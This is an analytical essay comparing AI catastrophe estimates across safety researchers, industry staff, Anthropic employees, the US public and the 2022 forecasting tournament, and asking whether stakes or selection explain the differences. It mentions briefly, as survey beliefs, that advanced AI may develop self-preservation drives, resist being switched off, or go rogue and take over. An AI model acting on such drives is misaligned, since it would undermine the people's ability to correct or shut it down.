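Safety researchers were clearly more worried, but their group seems to have had only seven people, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh. The industry averages similarly fit a group of 14. Seven people, mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent a profession. Even so, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, reprints Field's chart of how soon each career group wants human-level AI.

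The statement about wasting time is the closest to safety researchers' professional interest, so if their stake had slanted their answers, one would expect them to differ most from everyone else on it. But the three groups nearly agreed, and people in industry were the most willing to defend safety work. The numbers are tiny, and the wording also complicates this test, because a safety researcher might happily agree that safety work slows progress.

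Field describes two outlooks among the respondents. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that someone can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They know less about safety research and want human-level AI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they put more weight on safety and caution.

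The outlooks are real but fairly loose patterns. Field drew a link between two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must therefore hold some beliefs from each outlook.

People's beliefs about AI also correlated with whether and when they wanted human-level AI. Those who wanted it soon rated the claim that we can always turn off our AIs 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build it. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would sound reasoning, since people who believe we can always turn AIs off have less reason to wait.

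### How familiarity goes with concern

Most respondents knew little of the vocabulary of AI safety. For instance, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The share who knew the term well or fairly well was 21%, which the paper's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it. Similarly, 58% knew little or nothing about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

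People who knew terms such as "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI, compared with 41% of the others. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). This correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief, though Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong.

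The seven safety researchers alone could have produced most of the association between familiarity and concern. If all seven knew the term at least fairly well, and familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else, the difference between the two groups would create a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2, given the spread of answers that Field reports. The headline association may therefore show little more than that safety researchers know their field's terms and are worried about AI. Recalculating it without them would show how much is left.

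Field thinks many sceptics have not come across the arguments and might worry more if they did. This would also fit the AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate for extinction was higher among people who had thought more about the subject. If so, safety researchers give higher estimates than others partly because they know the arguments better.

The rival interpretation is selection, with knowledge of the vocabulary mainly marking someone as a member of a community of people who were already worried. One of Field's test terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about it in 2004. Recognising the phrase is probably better evidence of which websites someone reads than of how well they understand the danger.

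Familiarity with the vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. At least 14% of the sample therefore accepted much of the idea without knowing the term. Safety researchers were slightly less familiar with some technical concepts in machine learning, so the choice of terms partly determines which group counts as better informed. Field also did not test anyone's knowledge of the best arguments against catastrophe.

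Some effective altruists have worried that their movement filters people in a way that would mislead everyone. In a hypothetical example, the case for AI catastrophe has five steps, and each step convinces 70% of the people who hear it. Anyone who is unconvinced stops listening. If 1,000 researchers hear the first step, about 240 will hear the fifth, and about 168 will accept it.

In a survey of the people familiar with all five arguments, 70% would be convinced. But if all 1,000 people had heard the whole case and judged each step independently, only 17% would have accepted every step. The believers would also notice that, whichever step a sceptic rejected, most people who had heard it accepted it. All of this would be true whether or not the case was sound.

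### Do the arguments change minds?

Experiments can separate these explanations better, because researchers can decide who hears an argument. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the differences were too small to establish that any reading had an effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. But only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes teaches someone much less than they would learn from knowing the literature.

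AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a larger but informal trial with members of the American public. Katja Grace and Nathan Young showed each person one argument and asked for their estimate before and after. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

Grace and Young also included a dummy argument, whose only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Its effects were much like those of the other arguments, so people may have been reacting to being questioned rather than to the arguments. In an earlier round, the arguments came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. Knowing more about the debate can evidently reduce concern, depending on what a person learns.

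A live event had a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion with Nate Soares, who is MIRI's president and a co-author of the paper. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

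Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates, perhaps because nearly everyone who chose to attend was already worried. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates than the more familiar ones, although experts should have given the highest if knowledge steadily raised concern. If the arguments persuade people, newcomers should change their estimates most, because experts have heard the arguments before. But newcomers are also the most likely to defer to a confident speaker, and the study had no control group.

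There is also a little evidence about how people's estimates change after they join the field. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 69% of respondents said that since their first year they had lowered their probability for the field's best-known scenario, in which a single hostile system rapidly takes over the world. This would be unexpected if the field simply rewarded belief in its founding story. The paper cautions that respondents may have moved their worries to other scenarios, so their total estimates need not have fallen. Respondents were also recalling their earlier opinions, and the survey would have missed anyone who had lost interest in the danger and left.

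A single survey like Field's can't settle the matter, because respondents had already had years to keep reading about AI risk or stop, depending on whether it worried them. Field's respondents also included sceptics with substantive objections. Several who had read a forecast of rapid progress replied that nobody can simply extend a trend line into the future, an objection that learning the term "instrumental convergence" would not answer.

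### The missing sceptics

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe have stakes too. A scientist who has spent years telling journalists that extinction from AI is science fiction would be embarrassed to be wrong. Researchers who study present harms, such as bias and surveillance, compete with safety researchers for grants and public attention. Field contrasts two well-known computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. Both are publicly associated with their estimates and have something to lose by abandoning them.

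But researchers have hardly surveyed sceptics. Bensinger could reach worried people through their employers, but few organisations hire people because they doubt that AI will be catastrophic. Some sceptics also refuse to take surveys about extinction, as Thomas Dietterich did. AI Impacts acknowledges that a few people decline its survey because of their opinions, and that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take it.

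The available surveys offer only indirect evidence about sceptics. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone who doubts that route to powerful AI could still think the eventual danger serious. They also cite Bao and colleagues, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their views of AI's risks and benefits. About 21% were positive about AI, while 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. These categories concern AI's effects on society in general, so they can't show how many of the scientists dismiss the risk of extinction.

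A large recent panel also can't show whether worried specialists and sceptics answered differently, because Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report its answers only in aggregate. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continued. But "catastrophic" included any harm that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The panellists also saw one another's answers between rounds, so their opinions were not independent.

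A fairer test would recruit both sceptics and worried people who have stated their views publicly, and ask them all the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe and the same end date. A random half of each group would answer anonymously and the rest under their own names. If people stick to their positions to protect their reputations, the sceptics' estimates should be higher when anonymous, and the worried group's should be lower.

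## How do AI company employees compare with the public?

Employees of AI companies expect much faster progress in AI than the American public does. It is less clear whether they also expect more danger, because very few catastrophe estimates from them are available. The most recent large comparison, Anthropic's August 2026 poll of its own staff and US adults, measured expectations of what AI will be able to do, not its dangers.

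Employees of Anthropic or OpenAI would be a better test of financial bias than industry researchers in general, because their jobs all depend on the most capable models.

### Anthropic's poll of its own staff

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,334 Anthropic employees with 10,980 US adults. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), describes both surveys. The staff poll ran inside the company from 9 to 12 August and was open to every department. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public from 11 to 23 August through an opt-in online panel and weighted the answers to match the adult population. It asked half of these respondents about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030.

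| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% among workers |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

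AI company employees and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do, when asked about eight tasks ranging from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups.

The questions were about what AI can do, how quickly organisations will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it saves, and how easily people who lose their jobs will find new ones. None was about catastrophe, so we can't tell from the 91% whether Anthropic's staff are more or less worried than the public. Someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might conclude that people will soon lose control of it, or that it will cure cancer and make the world safer. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, even among researchers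 who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, few named existential risk or alignment as their main worry. How capable people expect AI to become is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think it will be.

Some of the gaps in the table also exaggerate how much the groups disagree about AI. Jobs at Anthropic are unusually easy to hand over to AI, and Claude already writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's repository, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A software engineer and a nurse could agree about the future of AI and still give very different answers about their own work. The question about Nobel-level discoveries doesn't have this problem, since everyone was judging the same achievement.

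If anything, the published figures understate the gap on that question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

### Stake, selection or experience?

A financial stake would lead Anthropic's employees to expect rapid progress, because the company is worth more if its products are about to become much more capable. That is what the poll found, but the other explanations predict the same result. Someone who thought AI was a passing fad would be unlikely to apply for a job there. Staff also see more of the technology than most people do. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, as Wilmers, Catipon and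 colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

The agreement about present abilities is weak evidence against the idea that staff talk AI up out of habit. If they did, they would probably rate today's systems more highly too. But anyone can check a claim about what AI does today, so wishful thinking may affect only their predictions about the future.

Staff also seem to expect some bad news. They predicted US unemployment above 12% in 2030, compared with the public's 8%, according to DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026). A language model wrote that news item, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction is to be expected because staff think AI will take over much more of their work, and people in both groups who think this expect more unemployment. It would be odd for a company to advertise mass unemployment, though a determined critic could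 still call the prediction marketing.

The 1,334 employees' opinions may also be far from independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, leads his staff with essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). If many employees took their forecasts from him, their agreement adds little to his own opinion.

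### The company as pollster

Anthropic chose the questions, polled its own employees and published the results, so it also has a stake in them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now publicly traded. A question about extinction would have been awkward, because a high average estimate from staff might alarm shareholders and a low one would make the founding fear look insincere.

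Sacher and colleagues may have had a more ordinary reason for leaving extinction out, though. They study the economy, and an estimate of extinction would have been no use in their calculation, which put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of economic growth. The median staff member's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, while the median adult's implied 5.4%.

Employees may also hesitate to be frank with their employer. An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, began by asking for the respondent's name. Giving a name hardly matters when the questions are about how often someone uses Claude. But if a survey asked about the chance that the company's work will kill everyone, a named employee might avoid giving a high number for fear of looking disloyal, or a low one for fear of looking complacent.

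The same questionnaire asked when each person had started work at Anthropic. If a confidential poll asked both that and how likely people think a catastrophe is, researchers could see whether recent recruits and long-serving staff give different estimates. A difference could also be due to some people leaving, or to the company now hiring people with different views. But if new recruits gave the same estimates as colleagues with five years at the company, it would be harder to argue that working there gradually changes what people believe.

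### Few catastrophe estimates from staff

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey is one of the few sources of catastrophe estimates from people at a named AI company. But at most 22 of the respondents were from OpenAI, and Bensinger had contacted people who worked on long-term risk, so their answers are weak evidence of the views of OpenAI's engineers, salespeople or lawyers. The company has also changed a great deal since 2021.

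Other surveys include company employees but don't report any one company's results separately. AI Impacts and Field put everyone in industry into a single group, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also has an industry group. These groups may include people from leading AI companies, but their answers are averaged with everyone else's.

Journalists often quote probabilities from the heads of AI companies, but these are a poor substitute for a poll of employees. A chief executive has a far larger stake than a typical employee and is speaking to investors and regulators as well as the interviewer. Even a completely sincere answer is one person's opinion. Employees who resign and warn of disaster are also unrepresentative, because most of their colleagues stayed.

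For a poll to be useful, an outside organisation would need to run it, promise confidentiality and ask the same extinction question that AI Impacts asks. A sample of 400 randomly chosen employees would be enough to detect most of the differences that people argue about, because the margin of error on a percentage would be about five points. It would be harder to get companies to allow the poll and employees to reply.

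### Experts and the public in the Pew surveys

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation that sells no AI products, put many of the same questions to AI experts and the public. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) published the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. The public sample was 5,410 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew found experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and 1,013 who lived in the United States replied. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because nobody knows the true make-up of the profession.

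| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over the next 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit me than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
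| Little or no confidence that companies will use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

These are attitudes to AI's effects in general, not estimates of catastrophe. Someone could expect AI to be good for the country on balance and still think it has a 5% chance of ending in disaster.

The question about personal benefit is unusual because it comes close to measuring a respondent's stake, as the respondent sees it. Among the experts, 76% expected to gain from AI, compared with a quarter of the public. Only 56% of the experts said AI would be good for the country, so at least a fifth expected to gain themselves without saying that the country would. Evidently, the experts don't all assume that whatever helps them helps everyone. It would be even more informative to know how the experts who expected to lose from AI judged its effect on the country.

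Experts were also optimistic about the technology without trusting the companies that build it. They lacked confidence in these companies almost as often as the public did. About 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 62% of the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours that this is one area where experts and the public agree.

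### Does an employer affect trust more than fear?

Pew's clearest difference by employer was in how much experts trusted companies and the government. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among university experts, 56% lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, as did 48% of company experts.

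The gap was therefore 21 percentage points on companies and 8 on government. If university experts were just warier of institutions, the two gaps would probably be similar. The extra 13 points fit the idea that people's stakes affect their judgement most when they are judging their own employers. Selection could also explain them, since someone who thinks companies are reckless has a good reason to stay at a university. Company employees may also know about precautions that outsiders don't see, although they would presumably know about the shortcuts too.

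Gender could explain some of the gap, but probably not much. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country, a difference of 27 points. If men and women differed by as much in their trust of companies, and the share of women were 20 percentage points higher among university experts, that would create a gap of only about 5 points (0.20 × 27).

By contrast, industry and academic researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Affiliation seems to shape researchers' views of companies more than their estimates of danger. That would make sense, because employees who criticize the industry are partly criticizing their own conduct and colleagues, while the probability of extinction is a more abstract question that many researchers have rarely considered.

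That conclusion is still uncertain, because groups with identical medians could still differ by nearly as much as Pew's gap on trust. The two surveys also sampled different people. O'Donovan and colleagues found little difference by employer on whether companies should need creators' permission to train on their work, so affiliation doesn't affect every opinion about industry conduct. The best test would ask the same researchers about both trust and extinction, and report the full spread of answers.

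### How worried, or how likely?

Polls of the public usually ask how worried people are, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be terrified, while someone who puts it at 20% may rarely think about it because she can do nothing about it. If 40% of a sample say they are worried, that does not mean the public puts the probability at 40%.

One poll shows how much the answers depend on what counts as worry. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026), which published the results as its first Public Record. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anyone who chose "somewhat worried" or stronger counted as worried.

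Job losses worried the most respondents (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). The closest item to catastrophe was AI "going rogue", which fewer people chose than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Anthropic's summary gives no figure for it, but the share was between a quarter and a half, because only the top three harms worried a majority and every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents.

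So at least one American in four was somewhat worried about AI going rogue, but that phrase could describe either a chatbot that deletes someone's files or one that exterminates humanity. Counting people who were only somewhat worried also makes the results hard to compare with Pew's, which count only people who are "extremely" or "very" concerned.

When researchers ask the public for a probability instead, the answer can change greatly with the format of the question, as it did in the 2022 forecasting tournament's public survey. A single percentage from a public poll therefore can't be used to judge whether company employees are too worried or not worried enough.

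### What members of the public have to lose

Most people don't work for AI companies or for organisations that warn about AI, but they aren't necessarily neutral, because their jobs may depend on what happens. In Anthropic's Public Record, worry about job losses was almost 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less, perhaps because AI can already do more of graduates' work. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that Claude users worried more about displacement if their jobs were more exposed to AI.

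This kind of worry follows a person's stake, but it needn't be a bias, since people in exposed jobs are in more danger of losing them. It would be misleading only if it spread to unrelated questions, so that fearing for her job made someone more likely to believe that AI would kill everyone. A pollster would have to ask the same people about both to detect that. People may also fear for others. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the public is increasingly worried about younger generations.

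Other members of the public have the opposite stake, because they like the products. A 2025 YouGov survey cited in Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* found that 56% of American adults used AI tools and 28% used them at least once a week. People who used AI at work every day were less worried about job losses than people who never used it (54% compared with 70%). The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on Anthropic's list. They also trusted AI companies more and were less likely to want development slowed or stopped.

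Anthropic suggests that its heaviest users worry little because early adopters have a different outlook to begin with. This is a simpler explanation than the idea that enjoying a product could make someone reluctant to believe it is dangerous. Experience may matter too, but it doesn't always reassure people, since the Claude users who reported the largest gains in speed were more worried about displacement.

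Companies that pay for public polls also have interests. Anthropic's account of the Public Record promotes the company's own policy proposals, which include mandatory independent safety testing. The finding that 71% of Americans want the government involved in AI helps its case. But Pew, which has no such proposals, also found that about six in ten Americans were more worried about too little regulation than too much. The Public Record also contains results that are unflattering to Anthropic. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed.

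### Opinions that are still forming

Many people have no settled opinion, and this is a bigger problem than the public's stakes. When Pew asked adults whether AI was more likely to help or harm them, 43% chose harm, 24% chose benefit and 33% were unsure. Only 9% of experts were unsure. If Pew had left out the unsure, as Sacher and colleagues did, the share of the public expecting harm would have risen from a minority to a 64% majority (43 / 67).

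Opinions can also shift quickly. According to the Korean summary, Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults Anthropic's questions in late September 2026. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44% in about a month, although the answers on economic growth had barely changed. This five-point rise is small compared with the 52-point gap between staff and the public, but it is as large as the median researcher's 5% estimate of the chance of extinction.

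Larger samples can't solve this. The Public Record's margin of error is only ±0.6 percentage points, but that figure covers only chance differences between samples. It doesn't reflect how respondents interpreted "going rogue" or whether they had thought about it before YouGov asked.

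## Why did experts and superforecasters disagree in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament?

At the end of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The tournament gave participants detailed definitions, months to think and money for good arguments, so they were less likely than people answering a quick poll to disagree only because they read the question differently or had never heard the other side's case.

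Careers in AI can't explain most of this gap, because experts on nuclear weapons and biology also gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters. Belonging to a community that worries about existential risk might explain more of it, but the results don't show whether that community changed people's minds or attracted people who were already worried.

### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The Musk Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it, and the last two also fund work on AI risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the organisers moved questions about pathogens into a separate survey because the funders worried about spreading dangerous information. That change can't explain why experts and superforecasters gave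 different answers to the same question about AI.

About 500 people applied to take part as experts after the institute contacted university departments, companies and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts chose 80 of them based on their publications and work histories: 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons, 9 in climate change and 15 who studied risks to humanity in general. Karger, the economist who led the study, calls this a convenience sample in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The experts do not represent any wider profession, and he accepts that they may have been younger and closer to effective altruism than most people would expect.

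The other 89 participants were superforecasters. The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and they could all revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again.

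Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe and a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They also had to explain their reasoning, and they wrote more than five million words.

The institute paid for persuasion directly, giving cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful. For short-range forecasts, it set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe. Such bonuses don't work for a forecast about 2100, since few people will change their answer today for $10 at the end of the century, and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

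### Paying people to predict each other

For the distant questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. They earned more if those predictions were close to each group's actual answers, which the organisers could check immediately.

Suppose the payment falls with the squared distance between a participant's prediction r and the group's median M:

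payment = a − b(r − M)²

A participant maximizes her expected payment by setting r equal to her expectation of M. If she thinks the group will weigh the evidence well, that expectation should be close to her own best estimate. But if she thinks the group is badly wrong, she earns the most by predicting its wrong answer. An expert who believes the risk is 10%, and expects superforecasters to say 0.4%, should predict 0.4%.

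There is some evidence that the method works on questions with known answers. Rodriguez and Harris report an experiment in which Karger and others divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

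The headline estimates in the XPT are the participants' own probabilities, and participants earned nothing for getting those right. A bias from money, reputation or ideology could therefore have affected the estimates without anyone losing a prize.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, also gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the five AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, compared with 3% among AI experts overall. It was 0.088% among the 16 top-scoring superforecasters. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this favours the lower estimates.

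But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed many forecasts together, so they may know each other's habits. Part of the link may also arise because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with a low estimate will find it easier to guess the superforecasters' low median, whatever the true risk.

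### How large was the gap?

The AI question covered human extinction or a fall in the world's population below 5,000. These are the medians for 2100:

| Group | Participants | Median for extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 0.38% |
| Experts in nuclear weapons, biology and other fields outside AI | 33 | 2% |
| AI experts | 32 | 3% |
| General existential risk experts | 15 | 4.75% |

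A few people in each group skipped the question. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and about earlier dates.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
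| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' estimates differ by more percentage points for later dates, but by a smaller ratio. The experts' estimate for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio matters when multiplying these probabilities by the harm of extinction, while the level matters more for a policy of keeping the risk below, say, 1%.

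The gap probably isn't due to chance. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times for most of the experts. At those ratios, a superforecaster interval containing 1% can't extend much above 2%, and an expert interval containing 6% can't extend much below 2%.

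The differences between kinds of expert are much less certain. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, so a 95% interval for their median runs roughly from the tenth-lowest answer to the tenth-highest. For 15 general risk experts, it would run from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest, so their higher median of 4.75% could easily be due to chance.

These intervals also don't measure how much individuals disagreed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the answers into annual risks and finds that, excluding zeros, the 95th percentile for extinction from AI was 489,000 times the 5th percentile. Seven people gave exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could change the mind of someone who really meant zero, but most of the seven were probably rounding down.

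### Experts outside AI

The experts from outside AI help test whether careers explain the gap. Their salaries did not depend on funding for AI research or AI safety, and they had not spent years telling people that AI was dangerous. If a career in AI were the main reason for high estimates, these experts' answers should have resembled the superforecasters'.

The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 2% among experts in other fields. The gap between superforecasters and the experts in other fields was therefore 62% of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts, or 80% on a logarithmic scale. At least on these medians, most of the disagreement remains when the experts don't have careers in AI.

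Nuclear specialists may have a reason to play AI down, since nuclear war and AI compete for attention and grants. But people who study nuclear war or engineered pandemics also have a professional stake in society taking catastrophes seriously. Those who took part had volunteered for a four-month tournament about the end of humanity, and some presumably shared friends, employers or funders with people who worried about AI.

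The experts were also gloomier about risks in their own fields. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same. So the cause of the gap does not seem to be specific to AI, its companies or its safety organisations.

Experts and superforecasters did agree about natural threats such as asteroids, putting the chance of extinction from these by 2100 at about 0.004%. This counts against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger or can't handle small probabilities. We would expect the same agreement if experts inflated only the risks their careers depend on. But people can also count asteroid craters, so forecasters have much less room to disagree about asteroids for any reason.

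People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A stake in AI alone would not explain this. Some participants may just see civilisation as fragile. Karger also suggests that someone who expects AI to help people make weapons should raise their estimates for several dangers at once.

### Community and commitment

Involvement in effective altruism is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement than a career in AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk.

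These are big differences, but neither trait measures a stake very well. Someone who went to one meetup counts the same as someone whose friends, spouse and employer all belong to the movement. Most experts had done less than 200 hours a year, and even 200 hours is only about four hours a week, which could be a hobby.

The headline results divide experts by field, not by whether they had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they don't show how much effective altruists contributed to the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians. Half of the AI experts gave 3% or more. If 42% of them had attended a meetup, as in the whole expert group, and all of those attendees were in the higher half, then only another 8% of AI experts, or about one in seven non-attendees, needed to give 3% or more. In that case, the typical non-attendee could have agreed with the superforecasters, and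 effective altruists could account for the whole gap. The results are also consistent with attendees and non-attendees giving identical answers.

The general existential risk experts come closest to a group defined by commitment to the subject. Their median estimate, 4.75%, was the highest of any group, as the stakes explanation predicts. But the group was very small, and its high median could also be the result of worried people choosing to study existential risk.

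Some of the other estimates fit poorly with the idea that experts were repeating their community's beliefs. In *The Precipice*, a book influential among effective altruists, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. The experts' median for extinction from AI was less than a third of his figure, while their median for nuclear extinction was more than five times his. Ord's definition was broader than extinction, which could explain his higher figure for AI but makes his lower figure for nuclear war harder to explain. The experts evidently weren't just copying the best-known numbers, although they could still have shared a general tendency to worry.

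Selection affected both groups, and some of it probably made the gap smaller. Three superforecasters told Karger that they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. If others felt the same way, those who took part were unusually worried for superforecasters. Experts who feared an imminent disaster may have been too busy trying to prevent it to spend 50 hours on forecasts.

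A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that self-selection may have widened the gap. Joining was normal for superforecasters, who enjoy forecasting tournaments, but it was a strange thing for a busy scientist to do. The scientists who agreed may therefore have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The commenter proposed giving participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics who don't study existential risk.

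The commenter's evidence was that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Those dropouts make it much harder to measure how people changed their minds, but they did not create the gap. Rodriguez and Harris report that the medians were already 6% for AI experts and 0.5% for superforecasters before any discussion. The final figures for extinction from AI also cover 29 of the 32 AI experts, so they presumably include earlier answers from most of the people who left.

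### What were they disagreeing about?

The two groups had fairly similar expectations of how capable AI would become. Their median dates for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, were 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

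They disagreed much more about the consequences. AI experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters put it at 2% to 3%. The experts were apparently more willing to believe that advanced AI would quickly transform everything else.

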